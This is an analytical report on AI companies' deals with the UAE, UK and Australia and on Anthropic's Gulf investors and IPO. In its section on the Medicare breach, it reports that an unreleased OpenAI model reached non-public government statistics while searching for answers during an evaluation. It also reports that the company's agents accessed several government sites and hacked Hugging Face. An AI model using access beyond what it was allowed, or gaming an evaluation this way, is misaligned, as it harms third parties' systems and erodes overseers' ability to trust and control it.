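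Secrecy will help only a little to protect the buildings, because Epoch AI already tracks the construction of Stargate UAE in satellite images. Iran may also have had help on the ground. Ali Rashid Al Nuaimi, an Emirati legislator, said that "sleeper cells" in the UAE had helped Iranian forces direct their attacks, according to Gulf News' *UAE faced ‘sleeper cell’ threats during Iranian attacks, Al Nuaimi says*.

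Iranian officials renewed their threats in October. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the Supreme National Security Council, told Iranian state television that Iran would target American technology in the region if attacked again (PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets, including data centers* (2026)). Later that month the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give finance, equity, land or energy to AI companies that aid military action against Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Much of what Emirati funds and G42 provide to OpenAI falls into those categories.

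Rezaei went further in a CNN interview on 29 November, claiming that attacks on data centres could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). About six analysts consulted by CNN disagreed, expecting sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but not to bring down the American one (Știrile ProTV, *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*). The threat to Gulf economies is credible, since Iran has already put Gulf data centres out of use. It can do this without destroying the computers, because a site can't serve anyone without power, cooling or data cables.

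### What dispersal and protection would cost

If the UAE builds many smaller sites, one strike can do less damage. But each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, as a column in The National points out. Air defences would also have to cover a larger area. The UAE has published no estimate of the extra cost.

Ordinary protection is affordable. EnterpriseAM, citing Forbes, reports that security consultants put fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers at $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs. For a $30 billion cluster, that would be up to $1.5 billion. Missile interceptors and underground halls could cost much more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that such measures make the economics of building in the Gulf look more uncertain. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant,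 says some developers' boards have become more cautious about new investment there.

The loss of performance depends on what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they must keep exchanging results, and a slow link can hold them all up. If two sites must exchange two terabytes after each training step, the transfer takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second, and expensive chips may sit idle during that time. Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging results less often, but this can make training less efficient.

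Answering users' requests is much easier to spread across buildings than training is, because a small group of chips in one building can handle each request. A dispersed campus would therefore suit the regional service that OpenAI has described, but would be a worse place to train a frontier model.

### The case for American sites in the Gulf

The argument that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to Beijing also applies to security. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. If Chinese suppliers equipped and ran the sites, Washington would have no inspectors there and no licence conditions to enforce. At sites that American companies run with American chips, Washington can demand records and threaten to stop future deliveries. It used that leverage to get G42 to remove Huawei's equipment.

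Building data centres in the United States has also become harder. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters favoured restricting them in 40 of 41 relevant local ballot contests, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Some American technology companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract it (AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*).

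Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the war is no reason to stop, because Ukraine has expanded its computing infrastructure under constant Russian attack. Winter-Levy argued before the war that such projects make the United States too dependent on other countries for something vital to its economy and security.

The argument about China is strongest for chips and ordinary AI services, where a Chinese supplier is a realistic alternative. It is weaker for the best chips because no rival yet matches Nvidia's newest ones for training, so Washington has room to insist on strict conditions without losing the sale. The argument also doesn't justify storing a lab's most dangerous model in the Gulf or training the next one there, because a Chinese competitor can't offer the UAE an American lab's weights unless someone has stolen them.

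## Agreements with the UK and Australia

The UK and Australia have offered much less than the UAE, which offers OpenAI buildings, chips and possibly billions of dollars in capital. Their governments have signed memoranda with labs, but the data centres OpenAI announced in both countries depend on private money. Both governments are also responsible for protecting the public from AI's risks, so they have to police companies they are trying to attract.

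### OpenAI's memorandum with the UK

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a memorandum with Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is in charge of British AI policy. The UK government published the text as *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). It has four short sections and contains no sums of money, quantities or deadlines.

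The first section sets out shared aims, including a British AI industry "rooted in democratic values" and sovereign AI in the UK, but doesn't require either side to do anything.

The second covers public services and business. OpenAI and DSIT will look for ways to use advanced models to make civil servants more efficient and to help citizens and small firms navigate public services. The two sides agreed only that this work "may include" justice, defence and security, and education technology, which are some of the most sensitive parts of government.

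OpenAI will help DSIT "identify potential routes" to getting the data centres the government wants. The company may explore joining the AI Growth Zones, where the government offers data-centre builders help with planning, grid access and, from 2027, energy costs.

Under the last section, on security research, OpenAI and the government will jointly study what AI models can do, what security risks they create and how to reduce those risks. They may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with the AI Security Institute, the part of DSIT that tests advanced models, and set up a new programme for sharing technical information. The text has no details on which models OpenAI would share, how early, or what the institute could publish.

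The memorandum states that it is voluntary, is not legally binding and does not affect future procurement. OpenAI therefore gained no right to a contract, and the government could still buy from a competitor, as Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* points out.

### Anthropic's memorandum with the UK

Kyle had signed a similar document with Anthropic's Dario Amodei five months earlier. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has the same closing terms but a narrower focus.

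| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services online | Look for uses across government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education |
| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure | Identify ways to deliver the government's plans, possibly by joining AI Growth Zones |
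| Security research | Continue working with the AI Security Institute | Work together on risks, possibly expanding the partnership with the institute |
| Other subjects | Science, start-ups, and data on how people use Claude | Skills workshops, start-ups, public engagement |
| Money | None stated | None stated |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding |

Anthropic's wording on security research is slightly firmer, because the company "will continue" work already under way. The difference matters little in practice, since neither side can enforce the agreement. The Anthropic deal was part of a wider AI plan in which the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

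### What the government has bought

British officials were already using OpenAI's models when Kyle signed the memorandum, so these uses did not result from it. OpenAI (2025) lists a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, the government's main website, and several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants. Another tool, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations in minutes, a job that takes officials weeks.

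OpenAI gives no prices, but tools of this kind may bring in little money. If a consultation attracted 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each (roughly 375 words), they would total 50 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, processing them all once would cost the government $500.

The best-documented project to follow either memorandum is an assistant for GOV.UK, which DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot. The assistant will start by helping people find work, training and support. Anthropic's announcement does not include a contract value. The choice suggests that OpenAI's earlier chatbot and its memorandum had not tied the government to one supplier.

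OpenAI probably earns far more from British consumers and companies than from government departments. In July 2025 it ranked the UK among its top three markets for paid subscribers and for developers building on its models. By September it had changed the ranking to top five without explaining why.

### Stargate UK

OpenAI announced a British data-centre project on 16 September 2025, to coincide with President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's partners in the project were Nvidia and Nscale, a data-centre company founded in 2024. *Introducing Stargate UK* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the project's purpose as running OpenAI's models in Britain for users whose computing must be under British jurisdiction, such as public services, banks, researchers and national security bodies.

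OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of, or consider renting, up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Nscale would provide the capacity at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England. The announcement mentions no government funding, so Nscale would presumably have raised the construction money and recovered it from OpenAI's rent.

The project was small compared with Stargate UAE, whose first phase should hold about 100,000 chips. The 23,040 chips at Nscale's planned site in Loughton, near London, would draw 50 megawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). At that rate, 8,000 chips would need about 17 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 67 megawatts. Cobalt Park currently has about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

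The rent is not public, but a later disclosure allows a rough estimate. In October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on an internal review that used about 7,000 chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If most of that money went on the chips, 8,000 chips would cost about $210 million a year at the same rate.

#### The pause

OpenAI never rented the chips. In April 2026 it paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that nobody had applied for planning permission or started building new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park.

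In October, International Business Times UK still described the project as paused and reported that OpenAI said it was exploring Stargate UK. OpenAI and Nscale had been in commercial talks in the spring, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*, but these reports give no sign of an agreement. The project should therefore count as an announcement, with no capacity in operation and no known rent paid.

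OpenAI's main regulatory concern was copyright. The government had proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, then withdrew the plan in March after musicians and other artists objected. But rules on training data have little direct bearing on Stargate UK, which OpenAI had presented as a place to run its models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", because OpenAI faces similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe.

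The complaint about energy is more convincing. If British electricity cost $100 per megawatt-hour more than electricity at an alternative site, running 17 megawatts all year would cost about $15 million extra, or 7% of the estimated rent. This would be a good reason to put the chips elsewhere unless enough customers insisted on computing in Britain and would pay for it. Few such customers may have come forward, though OpenAI has not said so.

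Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, suggested to Computer Weekly that OpenAI was also reducing its financial risks before a stock-market listing, and perhaps pressing ministers for clearer support. OpenAI had only promised to explore a lease, so it could do both at little cost.

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would have its largest research hub outside the United States. The hub brings skilled jobs to Britain, but it gives public services no local computing capacity.

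#### The money around it

The government advertised £30 billion of investment for the surrounding growth zone in the North East. Blackstone, an American investment firm, had committed £10 billion of this to a site at Blyth, and the other £20 billion was potential investment from future partners, according to Infrastructure Intelligence's *North-east AI Growth Zone to bring £30bn investment and 5,000 jobs*.

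The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asked DSIT about the £20 billion under freedom of information law. According to *Zoned by the Applicants*, by the blogger europeanpowell, the department described the figure as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The blogger, who advised Spotlight on its report, adds that the promised 5,000 jobs came from a data-centre developer's estimate. A minister said that 1,600 of them would be direct jobs, and that only 400 of those would remain after construction.

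Another part of the state-visit package, besides Stargate UK, has also run into trouble. American technology companies pledged about £31 billion around the time of the visit, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft has since reportedly ended its contract for the Loughton site, where grid officials did not expect to supply power until the 2030s. Nscale says the London grid problem does not affect its other contracts.

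On 28 October 2026 Andy Burnham's government published a Data Centre Covenant, which offers "strategic" data centres priority for grid connections if they meet five tests on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and security. The government hasn't yet defined "strategic". It expects the UK to need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, about three times the capacity of all the country's current data centres, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). The Covenant could help a revived Stargate UK get power sooner, but it may not make the power cheaper, because it requires data centres to pay a fair share of energy costs.

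### The department that promotes, buys and tests

DSIT has signed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, uses their models and wants them to put data centres in the UK. Its AI Security Institute also tests those models for dangerous capabilities. A harsh finding could embarrass a minister who had just praised the company, or put off an investment the minister hoped to announce.

Engadget raises a related worry that officials who come to depend on OpenAI's tools will favour the company in policy decisions. Even an honest official could do this if replacing the tools would be expensive, or if the company's staff are the experts the official knows best.

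Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) concludes that businesses dominate access to ministers and senior officials on the growth zones. According to europeanpowell, citing the report, businesses made up 79% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, and academics 3%. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reports that lobbying of British and Scottish politicians on AI generally has grown eleven-fold in three years, from 42 recorded contacts in 2022. Some of this is expected, since companies build the data centres and AI has become a much bigger subject. The counts also don't measure what the companies obtained.

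Staff also move between government and AI companies. Spotlight counted 38 former ministers and senior officials who took jobs with AI companies between July 2024 and September 2026, nine of them from DSIT. Imran Shafi, the department's director of AI opportunities, joined Nscale in June 2025, three months before Stargate UK. Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that recommended the growth zones, to lobby government in August 2026. europeanpowell objects to the rules that allow such moves.

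Supporters of the partnerships reply that the institute relies on them for access to models. Britain has no law that forces a lab to hand over a model before release, so the institute needs the lab's consent, which labs could withdraw if ministers treated them only as suspects. The institute can learn much more from an unreleased model, with safeguards switched off and the lab's engineers available to help, than from the product anyone can buy.

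This is a good argument for a testing partnership, but a weaker one for combining testing with sales and data centres. Both memoranda refer to existing work with the institute, so the labs had agreed to some cooperation before either document existed. The UK could have kept the testing agreements separate and let another department negotiate about growth zones.

The conflict is less dangerous in one respect because the institute isn't a regulator. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, so a lab has no approval to gain by offering investment. Pressure would more likely affect what the institute publishes, how quickly, and what it tells ministers privately, which outsiders would have trouble detecting. A legal right to test models and a duty to publish results after a fixed period would protect the institute better than assurances of independence.

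The copyright dispute is evidence against the stronger claim that the labs have captured British policy. Ministers dropped a proposal that AI companies wanted, and pressure from artists mattered more in that decision than the government's memorandum with OpenAI. Weeks later, OpenAI gave regulation as a reason for pausing its project, which had not resumed as of the October reports.

### OpenAI for Australia

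OpenAI's main agreement in Australia is with a company, the Australian data-centre operator NEXTDC. The two signed a memorandum on 4 December 2025, the day OpenAI launched OpenAI for Australia, to work together on planning, developing and operating an A$7 billion campus at Eastern Creek in Sydney (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI "intends to be an initial offtaker" and could take more capacity later. This is a little firmer than its language in Britain, where it spoke of exploring offtake, but it is not a lease, so NEXTDC can borrow little against it. The announcement does not state the number of chips, the price or the opening date, and it does not commit the Australian government to pay anything.

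The rest of the programme is cheaper and easier to deliver:

- OpenAI and three large Australian companies plan to offer AI training to more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. One million of these are small-business customers of Commonwealth Bank, which will make the material available to them.
- Start-ups can receive up to $15,000 each in credits for OpenAI's models, along with technical advice.

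The government was already using OpenAI's technology on a small scale. In September 2025 the Department of Veterans' Affairs was testing a search tool built on an OpenAI model, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. The tool summarises published information and has no access to the department's internal systems.

Anthropic, by contrast, has a memorandum with the government itself. The Australian Government (2026) published it on 1 April and describes it as an agreement to work together on the goals of its National AI Plan, which include spreading the benefits of AI and keeping Australians safe.

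### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics on a government portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and accessed no personal health records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review of its records that it began after learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology company. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI discovered it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later in September and said he was deeply disappointed by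 the delay.

The agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear, so the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology.

Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon accepted that this had been wrong.

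He described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Most worryingly, he admitted that Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email. The government therefore relied on the company responsible to find and report the breach.

Kwon told the committee what OpenAI had changed:

- It now notifies affected organisations immediately, even if it has only part of the story.
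- It monitors models in real time during tests, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.
- It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.
- It is setting up an Australian task force on the risks of more capable AI.

Some evidence suggests that the changes work. A week before the hearing, OpenAI warned the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The review is also a serious effort, since its 7,000 chips are nearly as many as OpenAI had considered renting for the first stage of Stargate UK. But OpenAI is still the main source for the review's findings.

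Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had also done its own search, covering hundreds of millions of transcripts, and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

#### What happened to the partnership

The government began investigating the breaches and reviewing its own IT security. It was also considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a requirement.

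Reports of the hearing mention no cancelled contract, no ban on OpenAI's products and no change to the Sydney campus. It is unclear whether the government or NEXTDC later reconsidered. The government can't cancel the memorandum because it didn't sign it, though it could refuse to put its own work on the campus. The Straits Times says the government is still keen to attract investment from American AI companies.

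The breach weakens one part of OpenAI's case for the campus, which is meant to handle "sensitive and mission-critical workloads" for government and others. A local data centre can keep Australian data under Australian law, but it would not have stopped the breach, because the agent reached the Medicare portal over the internet. A ministry that runs sensitive work on OpenAI's models also depends on the company to report its own failures promptly, wherever the computers are.

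### Being partner, customer and regulator at once

A government that combines these roles can still scrutinize the companies. Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI in public within two weeks of learning about the breach, despite the promised campus. The committee's mix of Labor, Liberal and independent members helped, because they had no agreement with OpenAI to defend. The UAE has no elected parliament with comparable independence, so a similar breach there could stay private if the government and the company both wanted that.

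A government that buys from an AI company has some influence over it, provided the government can change supplier. The UK is in a fairly good position because it works with both OpenAI and Anthropic and has built mostly small tools. Its influence would shrink if a large service came to rely on one company's models. But the known government contracts in both the UK and Australia look too small for their loss to affect OpenAI's revenue much.

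A government's hope for investment tends to give the company an advantage. Ministers presented Stargate UK as a success on the day OpenAI announced it, so the pause embarrassed them more than it harmed OpenAI. A government can reduce that advantage by withholding praise, and any special help with planning or power, until the company has signed a lease.

The memoranda add little to the government's power as a regulator. Neither British memorandum obliges a lab to report a breach, so in the same situation the UK would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill, as Australia did. OpenAI's new promise to notify victims immediately is also voluntary. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, for example, would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia by 3 September at the latest, a week before it sent the email.

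## Anthropic's decision to take Gulf capital

OpenAI takes money from Abu Dhabi and plans to run its models in a data centre there. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to seek Gulf money while still opposing large data centres in the region. He explained the decision to staff in a message that soon leaked, so his reasoning is unusually well documented.

### The sale of FTX's shares

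Anthropic first had to choose between Gulf investors in early 2024, when the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, wanted to sell its stake of about 8% in the company. FTX had bought the shares for $500 million before it collapsed, and the proceeds would go to its creditors rather than to Anthropic. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, according to The Block (2024), which relayed a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security.

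In March the estate agreed to sell most of the shares to about two dozen institutional investors for $884 million. CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024) names the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Mubadala wholly owns. ATIC agreed to buy almost 16.7 million shares for about $500 million, more than half of the total.

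Neither report explains why Abu Dhabi was acceptable and Saudi Arabia was not. Neither state is a democracy, and officials in Washington were already suspicious of G42, which Mubadala backs. Saudi Arabia's reputation in the United States was worse, partly because its agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, but CNBC's source gave a different reason.

Anthropic also lost nothing by excluding the Saudis, because other buyers wanted the shares and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if turning an investor away meant raising less for itself. The reported refusal covered only Saudi Arabia, so Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) overstates the change when it describes Anthropic as having first ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, then backtracked.

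Seven months after the sale, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could do for the world. He wrote that democracies need to be able to "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that autocracies can't overpower them. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes this and contrasts it with his later decision to take Gulf capital.

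Whether Gulf investment conflicts with Amodei's essay depends on how broadly one reads the essay. If he meant only that democracies should control the most capable systems, an Emirati shareholder with no say in the company is consistent with that view. If he also meant that autocracies should not gain wealth or influence from AI, Anthropic had already allowed an exception when ATIC bought shares in the company.

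### The memo of July 2025

Amodei sent his message on Slack, an office messaging service, on 20 July 2025, according to Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. He told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the text and published much of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors in the Middle East have "easily $100B or more" available.
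2. Without access to that capital, it is "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".
3. Anthropic can sell them a purely financial stake, with no control over the company or its technology.
4. Selling shares differs from building large data centres in the region, which would give authoritarian governments a hold on the supply chain of AI.
5. The investors will still gain some soft power, because Anthropic will hope for more of their money in later rounds.
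6. Some of the profit will go to "dictators".

Amodei thought Gulf capital was worth taking even though it would give the investors soft power and let dictators profit. He called the profits "a real downside", but thought it would be hard to run a company on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

The argument also depends on the assumption that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which few of the company's staff would have questioned. Someone who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race would see its easier access to capital as a further harm.

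The $100 billion is plausible for the region as a whole. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that QIA alone planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as its total assets at the time. A single lab can expect only a small part of such sums.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the capital was reasonable when he made it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.5 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2025. It spent $7.3 billion on computing over the full year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The claim looks weaker in hindsight because Anthropic later attracted far more money than it could accept, but Amodei could not have known that in July 2025. Some of the later investors also came because earlier money had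 helped the company grow.

How far a stake is "purely financial" depends on the rights that come with it. The known facts are consistent with Amodei's description. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) identifies Spark Capital as the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board. Reports on the state funds don't mention them receiving board seats, observers or access to technology. However, investors usually negotiate such rights in private agreements, which those reports don't describe.

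Information rights would matter more for MGX than for most shareholders, because it also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. But MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). It would risk its standing in the United States if it pressed an American lab for confidential information.

### Does money differ from data centres?

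Amodei's distinction holds up well for physical control. A shareholder in Abu Dhabi has none of a host state's powers over a company in San Francisco, and it can't take back money it has already paid for shares. If relations broke down, Anthropic would keep the cash, whereas OpenAI could lose the use of Stargate UAE.

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its customers. In September 2025, days after news of QIA's investment, it stopped serving organisations majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by entities from China and other "adversarial" countries. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or assist intelligence agencies. An executive told the Financial Times that the change could cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by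 Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

Taking Qatari money doesn't break this rule, because a fund with a small stake can't compel Anthropic to do anything. But the reasoning behind the rule also applies to the UAE, whose rulers can put pressure on companies they control, and the UAE is evidently not on Anthropic's list, since Microsoft offers Claude from data centres there. Anthropic's restriction depends on whether a country is America's partner or adversary, rather than on whether it is a democracy.

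The distinction is also harder to keep when the same people offer both money and data centres. Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs MGX, also needs tenants for most of G42's Abu Dhabi campus. MGX's shares in Anthropic don't entitle him to Anthropic's business. But if G42 asked Anthropic to rent space there, the request would come from a group whose money Anthropic might want again.

Singapore's GIC is an Anthropic shareholder that also became a landlord to the company. It first invested in September 2025. Eleven months later, GIC, Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian-owned investment manager, set up Theseus Infrastructure to build data centres for Anthropic. GIC and Macquarie's funds will own Theseus and provide most of the equity, and Anthropic will rent the sites under long-term agreements, according to the partners' announcement, *Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management, and GIC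 Announce Strategic Partnership*. Anthropic will also cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that the sites cause.

Theseus will begin in the United States, so Singapore's government gains no legal authority over the buildings. This supports Amodei's view, because it suggests a data centre's location matters more than its owner's nationality. A Gulf fund could finance a site in Texas on the same terms without its government being able to send officials into the building. The fund would still have more leverage as a landlord than as a shareholder, because Anthropic would depend on the building every day.

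### Soft power and the charge of hypocrisy

The memo is weakest in claiming that Anthropic needs Gulf capital but can stay independent of the investors who supply it. If Anthropic needs the money to stay at the frontier, it can't easily refuse those investors. Amodei's case for taking the money is therefore also a reason to doubt that the stake will remain purely financial.

The argument works if the money is useful but not essential, or if so many investors are willing that none of them can dictate terms. WIRED reported that Amodei wanted to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them. He worried that Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums that way.

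By November 2026, Anthropic was in a strong position to resist pressure from investors, who needed its favour more than it needed theirs. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic's bankers told prospective buyers of its shares that existing backers would get priority. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record* reported that more than half of the institutional investors that bid received no shares.

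That doesn't rule out some influence in the preceding months. An investor can influence a company without asking for anything if the company avoids offending it, for example by saying less about human rights in the UAE or about chip exports to G42. In 2025 Anthropic defended strict export rules for chips, which annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). MGX invested anyway, so these views evidently didn't deter Abu Dhabi. A better test of influence would compare what Anthropic said about chips for the Gulf before and after MGX became a shareholder, though a change could have other causes.

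Commentators have mostly accused Anthropic of inconsistency. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) calls the decision an "ethical reversal" but describes the dilemma as potentially unavoidable. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the company's wish to keep AI away from repressive regimes with its part-ownership by Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a "repressive dictatorship".

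Amodei had expected the charge of hypocrisy and answered it in the memo. According to WIRED, he argued that a company can consistently support a rule against something, then reluctantly do it once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it. This is a fair reply, since someone can favour higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

But the defence works only if the company keeps campaigning for the rule and if one more participant does little additional harm. Any lab could also use it. OpenAI could say that it would prefer all frontier data centres to be in democracies, but that the Gulf states will get them anyway. To show that its own conduct is better, Anthropic has to rely on the difference between selling shares to Gulf investors and placing chips and models in the region, a difference that the charge of hypocrisy does not undermine.

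### The state funds that invested

QIA joined Anthropic's next funding round, about six weeks after the memo. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for business and coding, and regarded language models as infrastructure for other AI applications, much like cloud or mobile networks. These are ordinary commercial motives, though the account comes from someone close to the deal.

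| Date | Shares sold | Total | Gulf state investors | GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | FTX's stake | $884 million, for FTX's estate | ATIC, about $500 million | No role reported |
| September 2025 | Funding round | $13 billion | QIA, amount undisclosed | Took part |
| February 2026 | Funding round | $30 billion | MGX, amount undisclosed | Joint leader |
| May 2026 | Funding round | $65 billion | MGX, amount undisclosed | Co-leader |
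| November 2026 | Public offering | $81.3 billion | MGX, amount undisclosed | No purchase reported |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic, GIC and Macquarie form venture to build AI data centres* (2026) describes GIC's role in the three funding rounds. In February, GIC led the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and MGX was one of five co-leaders. In May, four American firms led the round, and ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026) lists GIC among six co-leaders. MGX took part in the May round without a leading role.

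An investor that leads a round usually helps negotiate its price and terms, but leading doesn't show how much the investor paid or what rights it received. GIC is the only one of these funds whose total investment has been reported. It had invested more than $4.5 billion by the autumn of 2026 and owned about 1% of Anthropic, according to one unnamed source cited by The Business Times.

When MGX invested in May, it said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", as well as more computing capacity and new products, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. The statement is welcome but not binding, and MGX might still accept less safety work if that raised the value of its Anthropic shares.

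Abu Dhabi's total holding in Anthropic is larger than MGX's alone. The National also names the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, another state investor, among Anthropic's major backers, and Mubadala may still own the shares that ATIC agreed to buy in 2024. The reports don't add these holdings together.

Reports on the funding rounds do not mention a data centre or government contract in the Gulf as a condition of investment. In 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build custom data centres in the United States, including in Texas and New York.

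### The listing in November 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, known as an S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed the public version on 26 October. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the proposed range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

The public offering was for 980 million shares. The co-founders sold 23.6 million of them, worth about $2 billion, and Anthropic sold the rest. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The underwriting banks could buy up to 147 million more shares, which would raise another $12.2 billion.

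Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in the separate private placement, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO*. Nvidia took $10 billion of the shares. No state fund was among the seven, and MGX instead added to its holding during the public debut.

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.27 trillion based on shares outstanding, or $1.75 trillion including employees' options and other promised shares, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). PitchBook, a research firm, reported orders for about six times the shares available.

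#### How much MGX gained

An MGX spokesperson told The National that at the close of the first day of trading, MGX's Anthropic shares were worth roughly $20 billion more than it had paid for them. The shares must have been worth more than that gain, so MGX owned at least about 1.6% of those outstanding. Amazon owns nearly 15% and Google about 13%.

The gain is unrealized. The price fell about 8.5% the next day, to around $88.90, which would have cut the value of MGX's holding by at least $1.7 billion. Investors who bought before a listing usually have to wait before selling, and PitchBook expects the restrictions on Anthropic's existing holders to lift in stages.

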